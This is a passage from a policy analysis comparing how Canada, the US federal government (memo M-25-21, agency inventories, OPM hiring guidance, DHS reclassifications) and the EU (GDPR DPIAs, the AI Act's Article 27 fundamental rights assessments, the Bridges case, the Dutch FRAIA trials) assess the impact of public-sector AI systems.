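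The form has grown. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and treated a system's autonomy largely as a choice between full and partial automation. Old and new assessments are hard to compare because the maximum raw score, now 169, was at one point 126. A score of 40 was then Level II but is now Level I. Anyone reading an assessment, or testing whether high scores predict trouble, needs to know which version the department used.

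The tool most needs a test of whether its scores predict harm. Officials chose the weights after consulting experts, and the choices look reasonable, but each weight is a forecast about which features of a system lead to harm. The directive already requires departments to monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective their systems are. If the Treasury Board compared those results with the original scores, it could find out whether Level III systems cause more harm than Level II systems, and whether systems that earned the 15% deduction turned out safer.

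Australia's federal government has developed its own impact assessment tool, which 21 agencies piloted. The deadline for agencies is 15 December 2026, so nobody will be able to compare their record with Canada's for some time.

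## The US federal government's rule for high-impact AI

Under the US rule, a federal agency decides only whether a use of AI is "high-impact", without scoring it or assigning it a level. If it is high-impact, the agency must complete an impact assessment and follow six other practices, or stop using the AI. If it isn't, none of the seven requirements applies. An agency that underrates a system may therefore never assess it, whereas a Canadian department that makes the same mistake may place the system one level too low.

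The rule is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually known by its number, M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent it to agencies on 3 April 2025 and gave them 365 days to put the required practices in place.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a 2024 memo from the Biden administration, and kept much of it. The older memo covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, while the new one has a single high-impact category. Both list uses that agencies must presume to be covered, according to FedScoop, a news site about federal technology. OMB dropped the explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Gender Shades found this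 kind of gap in the error rates of facial recognition. Agencies must still describe what their data contain about legally protected groups and plan for unlawful discrimination.

### What makes a use high-impact

AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions. Its output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the effect of that decision or action must be significant, material, binding or legal in at least one of six areas:

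1. privacy, civil liberties and civil rights
2. the chance to get education, housing, insurance, credit, work or a place in other programmes
3. the use of essential government services and resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety and critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, including classified information

An agency therefore has to judge how much the decision matters and how much it depends on the AI. Most disputes since then have been about the second question.

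OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, vehicles and robots that could seriously injure someone, immigration risk assessments, fraud detection in public services, and hiring and firing in the federal workforce. The police category includes facial recognition and crime forecasts, so it covers the street-level forecasting tools that the Canadian directive probably doesn't cover. The American rule is otherwise narrower than Canada's. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people and AI used in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices.

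The presumption that AI is high-impact applies when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the 15 categories. An agency can rebut it by finding that the AI is not a principal basis. An official sends written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who must give them to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

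OMB's text supports both a broad and a narrow reading of "high-impact." An agency can find a use high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and the text's description of AI risk includes systems that only inform a decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. An agency can cite that footnote to keep a tool out of the category.

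### The assessment and the other practices

An agency must complete the impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact use. The document has to cover seven matters:

1. the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
2. the quality of the data and whether the data and model suit the purpose
3. the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
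4. a schedule for reassessment, and the procedure after a significant modification
5. the costs and expected savings
6. the comments of an independent reviewer
7. the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The comparison in the first item would give assessors a baseline, which they often lack. The third item covers the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it, so an agency can record that delay would also hurt people. The fourth item calls for reassessment after a significant modification, which is one that changes the system's impact so much that earlier tests or documents would now mislead people. A new purpose or setting can count as a significant modification.

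The independent reviewer works for the same agency, and the only condition is that they took no part in developing the system. The official who signs must receive the reviewer's comments but may go ahead regardless. Canadian departments can choose an outside reviewer and must publish the review or a summary. OMB doesn't require agencies to publish either the review or the assessment.

Agencies must also test a system before deploying it. If a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agency can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. After launch, the agency must monitor performance, train the system's operators and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Users and the public must have a way to send comments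 "where appropriate", and in both cases each agency decides what is appropriate.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers any pilot that contributes to decisions about real people.

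The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver.

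An agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless the use has an exemption or a waiver. It can't keep a tool running while it finishes the paperwork. No Canadian department is under such an explicit instruction to switch a system off.

Each agency must enforce the rule against its own systems. The only outside body with a formal role is OMB, which can ask for reports and hold reviews. OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an unassessed system can't rely on it in court. A chief AI officer must both promote AI in the agency and oversee the safeguards, and OMB itself wrote the memo partly to speed up adoption. Metcalf and colleagues warned of "legal endogeneity", in which an organisation's own procedures come to define compliance, and this arrangement makes that more likely.

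### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and compared some of their answers with their AI inventories, the lists of AI uses they must publish each year. It reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What the public record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; non-compliant uses paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
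| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Nine compliance fields filled in for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; four uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress; independent review not completed |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two uses |
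| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate anything | No risk levels in the inventory |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified; its only deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
| Energy | No reply | Two uses reclassified |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

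The best evidence that the rule changed something comes from Veterans Affairs, which withdrew four high-impact systems from use. It had by far the most such systems among the agencies that answered, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. However, a completed field shows that an official reported a safeguard, not how well the safeguard works.

NASA's answer doesn't match its inventory. Under OMB's rule, independent review is part of the assessment and monitoring is a separate required practice, so a use that lacked both should have stopped on 3 April. The environmental agency's one deployed system should also have stopped, unless it had a waiver. FedScoop reported no shutdown in either case. The State Department's missing information is harder to judge because OMB requires agencies to offer an appeal only when appropriate.

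Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that the memo kept many of the 2024 practices, so agencies had been working on them since March of that year.

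Other agencies avoided the deadline by reclassifying their systems. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Energy Department changed Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been right, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely decides anything about anyone, and few people would think a records system needs a civil rights review. But OMB's category covers uses rather than products, and staff can also ask a general assistant to summarise job applications or compare complaints. Classifying all of Copilot as not high-impact is therefore safe only if the laboratory also controls how people use it.

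Most inventories didn't mention waivers, and the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with one in use. It waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, even though the department had classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't have to review it. The scarcity of waivers could mean that agencies found the practices easy to follow. It could equally mean that reclassification was simpler, since agencies must certify a waiver every year and report it to OMB, while a finding that a use isn't high-impact requires no yearly renewal and none of the practices.

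### Hiring and the meaning of "principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies on how to classify AI used in recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists four uses as generally not high-impact: writing job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before an offer, and analysing completed hiring. The second matters most because it includes screening résumés and checking whether applicants meet minimum qualifications, while OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

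OPM argues that whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review is the justification and the AI output isn't a principal basis. OPM accepts that a human signature alone isn't enough. If officials merely ratify the AI output, or repeat its reasons without checking them against the application, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Each agency also has to examine its own process and document its finding.

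This test is better than asking whether a human is involved, because it concerns what the human does, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and one official needs ten minutes to read each application in full, or about 67 hours for all of them. Reading only AI summaries, at two minutes each, would take about 13 hours, but the official would then be using the summaries to justify decisions, so the tool would be high-impact. If the official reads every application in full, the tool is not high-impact, but it saves almost no reading time.

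In practice the saving probably comes from cases in between, where the AI directs the official to the relevant page. OPM's conditions are in tension over how much else the official must then read. The official should consider the entire package and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. But OPM also tells agencies to establish accuracy through sampling, sufficient "to support the official's reliance", which implies that officials won't check everything. An agency could settle the matter by comparing decisions made with and without the summaries. For a high-impact use, this comparison would fit naturally into the required pre-deployment testing. For other uses, OPM relies on sampling, and no independent reviewer has to see the results.

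Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but called the treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of a wider problem. A tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job, yet an agency may conclude that this use isn't high-impact because the tool doesn't make the decision. Canada's directive would cover such a tool even if it only wrote summaries.

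US agencies also disagree about which AI counts as high-impact. Internal Revenue Service policy includes AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit, according to Money. Under the Office of Personnel Management's approach, a tool that merely informed an independent decision would fall outside the category. The same software could therefore need a full assessment at one agency and none at another, even if it affected people in the same way.

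The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the use wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, disagreed, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inspector general has the better case, at least as a starting point, because detecting fraud in government services is on OMB's list. Even if an investigator later establishes the facts independently, the flag still determines which borrowers get investigated.

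The inspector general also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. At the April deadline, the SBA had reported no such uses, as had the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Without a process for identifying them, the SBA's report was weak evidence that it had none. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process.

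### Gaps in the inventories

Most people can see this process only through the inventory. A system may be missing from it or listed with required fields left blank. Even when an agency fills in every field, readers may learn almost nothing about the system's dangers.

AI systems are often missing from agencies' inventories. The Small Business Administration's (SBA) fraud pilot wasn't in its inventory, and the agency published no inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, about several AI tools that help build criminal tax cases, but GAO did not find them in the IRS inventory. It also found that more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI was supposed to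 help the agency. FedScoop reported that the FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public list. Some omissions may be lawful, since agencies can withhold sensitive uses, but outsiders can't tell which omissions are lawful and which are oversights.

In September 2026 the tax inspector general reported on five IRS AI use cases and found documents describing the tests in only one of them (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Staff said the agency had been checking its data but hadn't made it a priority to write the checks down or standardise them. Five cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but without records of testing, the official who accepts a system's risk has little evidence to judge it by. The IRS promised to complete assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months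 after OMB's deadline, so it was evidently running some of them without finished assessments in the meantime.

### Homeland Security

Outsiders study the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory more closely than any other agency's. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Mistakes in this use can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

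GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that the department add all the required information to its inventory, but a check the next year still found gaps. In February 2026, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information. This was progress, but as EconoTimes explains, GAO checked only what was in the filing, not whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people.

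Mobile Fortify's entry is complete but doesn't show how often the app misidentifies people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the app to photograph people and check their identity against government databases. The Department of Homeland Security lists it as deployed and high-impact. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gave no results. ICE's entry adds that the agency doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of the department operates.

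On 21 October 2026 the legal news site Just Security published Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*. They argue that the public can't use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems, and that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Their conclusion is consistent with GAO's, because GAO checked a version from before the April deadline for required information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, writing later, also considered whether that information was useful.

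In between, the department had revised its list. It missed the deadline and posted an update in July, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared with the January version. It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally filled in their safeguard sections. But several systems had changed category or status:

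- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had previously completed.
- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and removed its safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.
- The department downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition, explaining that officers use it as an advanced search and that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision.
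- The airport security agency raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as not applicable.

The first change looks like a breach of OMB's rule, which requires a public justification for each such finding. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the customs agency had "deleted the evidence" of work it had already done. The second may be allowed if the reader is running on a limited scale and for a limited time, but the inventory doesn't show either. For the visa database, the public at least has a stated reason it can dispute. The upgrade also deserves some credit, since it shows that agencies can reclassify tools in both directions. It is hard to see why appeals wouldn't apply to a tool that, as Bowman noted, could contribute to someone being detained or refused travel.

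The department also retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019. The department didn't explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the new rule played a part. A Brookings researcher guessed that the tool hadn't helped. With a published assessment, the public would know what the score was meant to achieve and whether it did.

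The department defends its lower classifications largely by citing human review. Its tool ELITE, for example, extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check these leads before they act. The department presumed the tool high-impact and then determined that it wasn't. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defence a fallacy, and for some tools she is surely right. An officer can confirm that an address matches a warrant without ever considering the people the software left off the list. Officials elsewhere also doubt that people can keep reviewing carefully as AI takes on more work.

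The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy of October 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even the rules on prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. OMB allows waivers only for the high-impact AI practices, and only on one of two specific grounds. The department's waiver power is much broader, and it belongs to the official whose job includes promoting AI.

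### The case for a lighter process

The government has good reasons to keep the high-impact category narrow. OMB argues that unnecessary procedures delay useful services and that safeguards should match the risk. An agency that treats every chatbot as dangerous will have less time to review the systems that are dangerous. Slow reviews also harm people the assessments never mention, such as a veteran who waits longer for a scan to be read because an AI tool is still under review.

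In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), argues that a personnel officer who tries AI in recruitment risks blame, while others in the agency get the benefits. Many therefore do nothing. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait. After agencies told OPM what was holding them back, OPM concluded that they were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously.

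The argument about incentives is convincing, but it supports clear guidance more than it supports removing the assessment. An agency assesses a hiring tool once, with updates, and can then use it for thousands of applicants, so the assessment may add very little work per applicant. OPM supplies hiring software to other agencies and could share one thorough assessment with all of them. OMB already encourages agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance and to streamline approvals for similar uses. Starr also doesn't estimate how many of the 87 days AI would save, or how many an assessment would add.

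The wider record also doesn't suggest that the safeguards have stopped agencies from using AI. Agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation, and Froude writes that they now deploy more than ever. Most of that growth could be in harmless tools, so it doesn't refute Starr on hiring. But ICE put a résumé screening tool into use in January 2026, three months before the deadline, and retired it within about six months. Veterans Affairs reported on safeguards for 90 systems on time, while agencies with far fewer systems did not. This suggests that priorities and staff matter at least as much as how burdensome the process is.

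Proportionality is the government's strongest reason, and it applies well to Energy's office assistants but poorly to the traveller identity tool, whose safeguard entries disappeared along with the label. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) found that inventory descriptions are typically a single sentence and that there is generally no public consultation, so few outsiders could challenge such a change even if they noticed it. OMB could keep the category as narrow as it is now and still require agencies that downgrade a system to leave the old entries online, with the reason next to them. The agency has already done that work, so keeping it public would take almost no effort.

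## Fundamental rights assessments in Europe

European legislators wrote the duty to assess into statute, so people can rely on it in court, whereas Americans can't rely on OMB's memo to challenge an agency's poor assessment of its AI. In 2020, for example, a man from Cardiff persuaded the Court of Appeal that his local police had not properly assessed their facial recognition cameras.

His case partly concerned the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Fundamental rights are those that a constitution or treaty guarantees, such as privacy, equal treatment, free expression and education. A FRIA can involve any of these rights, so assessors have to decide whether to weigh a small threat to one against a grave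 threat to another, and if so, how.

### The data protection impact assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must carry it out. Three kinds of processing always require a DPIA: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer would normally fall under the first.

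The document has to contain four things:

1. a description of the processing and its purpose
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures the organisation will take against those risks

The organisation should ask the people concerned for their views "where appropriate", and it has no duty to publish the result.

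If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it begins. The authority has eight weeks to reply in writing, or up to 14 in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. This is a strong power on paper, since Canada requires outside approval only at its highest impact level and OMB's memo doesn't require it at all. But the organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains. If it concludes that its measures are sufficient, it can start at once, and the authority may never see the DPIA unless somebody complains.

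### What the judges found wrong in South Wales

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist of up to 2,000 images. An officer checked each possible match before anyone acted on it, and the software discarded all other faces almost immediately. The police used it on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, which led to two arrests, and at the city's Motorpoint Arena in March 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was present both times and sued. He lost at first, and the lower court let the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) stand, though *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon, describes the force's documents as having "just about passed muster".

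The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with the right to private life only under rules that limit officers' discretion, and the judges found too few limits on who could go on the watchlist and where the cameras could go. One police document allowed the force to list "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone the police were interested in. The DPIA left out that category, so the force's documents were inconsistent about whom it was looking for. The DPIA also recorded that the force had used the cameras at all types of event, from concerts and sports to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this record of past use did not limit where the police could use the cameras next.

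The DPIA was deficient because of these gaps. In it, the police had discussed Article 8 and concluded that AFR Locate would comply. Since AFR Locate did not comply, the judges held that the police had neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor set out measures against the risks that came from such wide discretion, both of which the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 requires.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. The judges thought some criticisms of the DPIA were unfair, because it had acknowledged that the cameras might intrude on privacy and would capture large numbers of people. They didn't decide whether the DPIA should have covered racial and gender bias, the consequences of a false match, or the effect on free expression and assembly, because those complaints fell outside this ground of appeal. A police force still can't tell from the case whether a DPIA must consider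 people who stay away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

Finding the two gaps required no forecast, though it may seem harsh to fault the police for a legal mistake that the lower court had also made. Anyone drafting the DPIA could have asked what would stop an officer from adding a neighbour to the watchlist. Even a thorough audit of the software's error rates would not have covered that question.

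Bridges also won on a separate duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. The force had completed an equality assessment in April 2017 and never did another. An expert witness said the force would struggle to confirm whether its software was biased without knowing which data the manufacturer had used to train it. The lower court thought there was "an air of unreality" about this part of the case. The Court of Appeal thought the issue raised a serious public concern, and listed the principles that govern the duty, including that a public body without the relevant material must acquire it. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, scores unknown answers at the lowest option.

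Court review is demanding but slow. Bridges first encountered the cameras in December 2017 and won his case in August 2020. He also had to know that the police had scanned him, and it is easier to notice a marked camera van than software that ranks files in an office.

### Who must assess under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Developers of these systems have other duties, but Article 27 assigns the fundamental rights assessment to the deployer, which knows better than the developer whom it will use the system on. According to *Article 27* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must do the assessment for any listed use except critical infrastructure. So must any deployer, public or private, that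 uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants is therefore exempt from the assessment, while a city council using the same software is not, even though the Act treats this use as high-risk. The company will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but the gap is odd because a rejected applicant misses out on a job either way. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU complains of "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards".

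The assessment must cover six matters:

1. how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
2. for how long and how often it will use the system
3. which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The duty applies to the first use. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", or on one that the developer has already carried out. It must update the information once it considers any of the six matters out of date. Reusing an assessment saves small councils a lot of work, but a developer in another country can hardly know which residents of a particular town depend on a benefit.

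After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, though some exceptional cases are exempt. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for a reply. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but the public can't read summaries about policing or migration. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work.

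| Question | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The organisation that decides how to use the data | The deployer |
| When? | Before the processing starts | Before first use, then whenever the information is out of date |
| What counts as an impact? | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from the use of their data | Specific risks of harm to the groups the system is likely to affect |
| Who sees the result? | The organisation, and the regulator if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority; for most public authorities, the public sees a summary |
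| Who can stop the system? | The organisation, the data protection authority or a court | The deployer, or the market surveillance authority under its general powers |

A bank or a benefits office will often have to do both a fundamental rights impact assessment and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The EU amended Article 27 in 2026 so that a deployer can refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA, or copy them in, where they already meet the article's requirements. This is sensible for the description of the system, which would be the same in both documents. But deployers may also copy the discussion of rights, which would often be inadequate because a DPIA usually covers only some of them.

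On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the official form, which its AI Office had developed with advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The form follows the order of Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission has also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems.

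### The delay to December 2027

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before then, the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay covers systems that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported when the Commission proposed it. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

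Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. They argued that the added costs of starting on time would have outweighed the benefits. In February 2026, the standard on AI risk management was still a draft that had not reached public consultation, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

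A better argument for delaying Article 27 than the lack of standards is that deployers must submit an official form, and in August 2026 no draft of it existed. Some countries had also not yet set up the authorities that would receive it. Standards mostly help developers, and a deployer can work out whom its own benefits office might harm without them.

One argument against the delay is that organisations seldom learn to do an assessment before they have to, and in the meantime they can put systems into use without one. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), based on interviews with developers, deployers and experts, found that many of them don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency called for the Act's "timely implementation". Data protection and equality law still apply, but they leave many rights to the deployer's discretion.

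The treatment of older systems is harder to defend than the new date. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer lawfully sold even one copy before that date, later copies of the same model are exempt too. Apparently, a bank could buy an unchanged credit-scoring model in 2029 and owe no FRIA because another bank had bought it in 2027. Public authorities have to bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, but private lenders and insurers have no such deadline. Developers now have a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, which could discourage improvements.

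### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but doesn't specify how to rate them. The Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has proposed a method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the elements of a model form. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, May 2026) is guidance he wrote for the Commission's research department, which has to judge whether AI projects that apply for EU money are ethical. It isn't official EU guidance or binding, but Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act.

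He thinks a DPIA alone is not enough. It should in principle cover every right that the use of data could affect, but he argues that in practice assessors justify their decisions in the language of data protection, and their reasoning about other rights disappears. According to a summary by BioDiritto, an Italian project on law and the life sciences, the agency's report similarly found that current assessments concentrate on data protection, technical matters and discrimination, and neglect many other rights that AI can affect in areas such as asylum, education and policing.

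Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor judges likelihood by how probable the harm is and how many people would face it, and severity by how grave the damage would be and how hard it would be to undo. The assessor doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

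Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI designs for deciding who gets a mortgage. Design A uses postcodes, and tests show that it turns down nearly everyone from a few districts where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. A refused family loses the house it wanted, even if it wins an appeal months later. The bank gives the highest answer to all four questions and rates the risk of discrimination very high. Design B uses customers' spending records instead of postcodes, which creates moderate problems for several rights. The last two rows show what would happen if the bank turned the ratings into numbers from one to four.

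| Right | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high | Medium |
| Consumer protection | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | Low | Medium |
| Private life | Low | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Low | Low |
| *Total, if the bank added scores* | *9 of 20* | *9 of 20* |
| *Average* | *1.8* | *1.8* |

The two designs have the same total, and both average just below medium. A manager who saw only the total would have no reason to prefer either, although Design A shuts a minority out of home ownership. The bank could also bring Design A's total down to eight by explaining its loan terms more clearly, without changing how it uses postcodes. With separate ratings, the discrimination stays visible as "very high" until the bank addresses it. Canada's score is a sum, so it allows this kind of offsetting.

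The method still lets the bank choose a convenient answer, particularly about how many people a harm could reach. If the affected districts supply 3% of the bank's applicants, the harm reaches few of its applicants overall but almost everyone in those districts. Measuring the harm against all applicants could lower the discrimination rating without making the families any better off. A bank should have to state which group it counted, and for discrimination it should measure the share of the affected group that is harmed.

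Some methods do use numbers. *FRIAct* (2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix of severity and probability to score the risk to each right. Separate scores need not hide a grave risk to one right the way a combined total would. But the numbers may look more exact than they are. Nobody has measured the distance between medium and high, so a score of four doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of two.

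Organisations that want to try something like Mantelero's approach can use a free tool from Catalonia. He led the working group that built a FRIA model for DPD en xarxa, a community of data protection officers, according to an interview with him by the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT. The community's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines a DPIA and a FRIA in one form. Deployers describe the project, the AI system and the organisations involved once, and the form then asks whether the project needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both. They still have to examine rights beyond data protection.

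### What 15 Dutch organisations learned

Dutch officials began work on fundamental rights assessments before the EU did. In 2021, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. That same year, Utrecht University produced the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry. FRAIA is a set of questions for a team to discuss together, and it covers simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI. The first part covers why the organisation wants the algorithm, the second its data and how it works, and the third how staff will use it. In the fourth part, the team identifies the rights at stake, considers how seriously the algorithm affects them, and decides whether its benefits justify those effects.

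In 2023 the ministry paid for trials with outside moderators, half from the university that wrote the tool and half from a government technology team. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 15 cases came from seven municipalities, two provinces, the tax administration, the military police and several other bodies. The organisers first invited only municipalities but got too few applications. They then opened the trials to other organisations and still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations couldn't tell whether a piece of software counted as an algorithm or whether it affected anyone's rights.

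Participants mostly liked using FRAIA, and those who had doubted it were pleasantly surprised. Many valued hearing how lawyers, technical staff and ethics advisers saw the same system. Suppliers who took part helped officials understand how the software worked. One participant said FRAIA had "brought things to light" that the organisation needed to act on, some of them outside the project. Most organisations found that FRAIA and the DPIA contained many of the same questions, and would have liked a single form.

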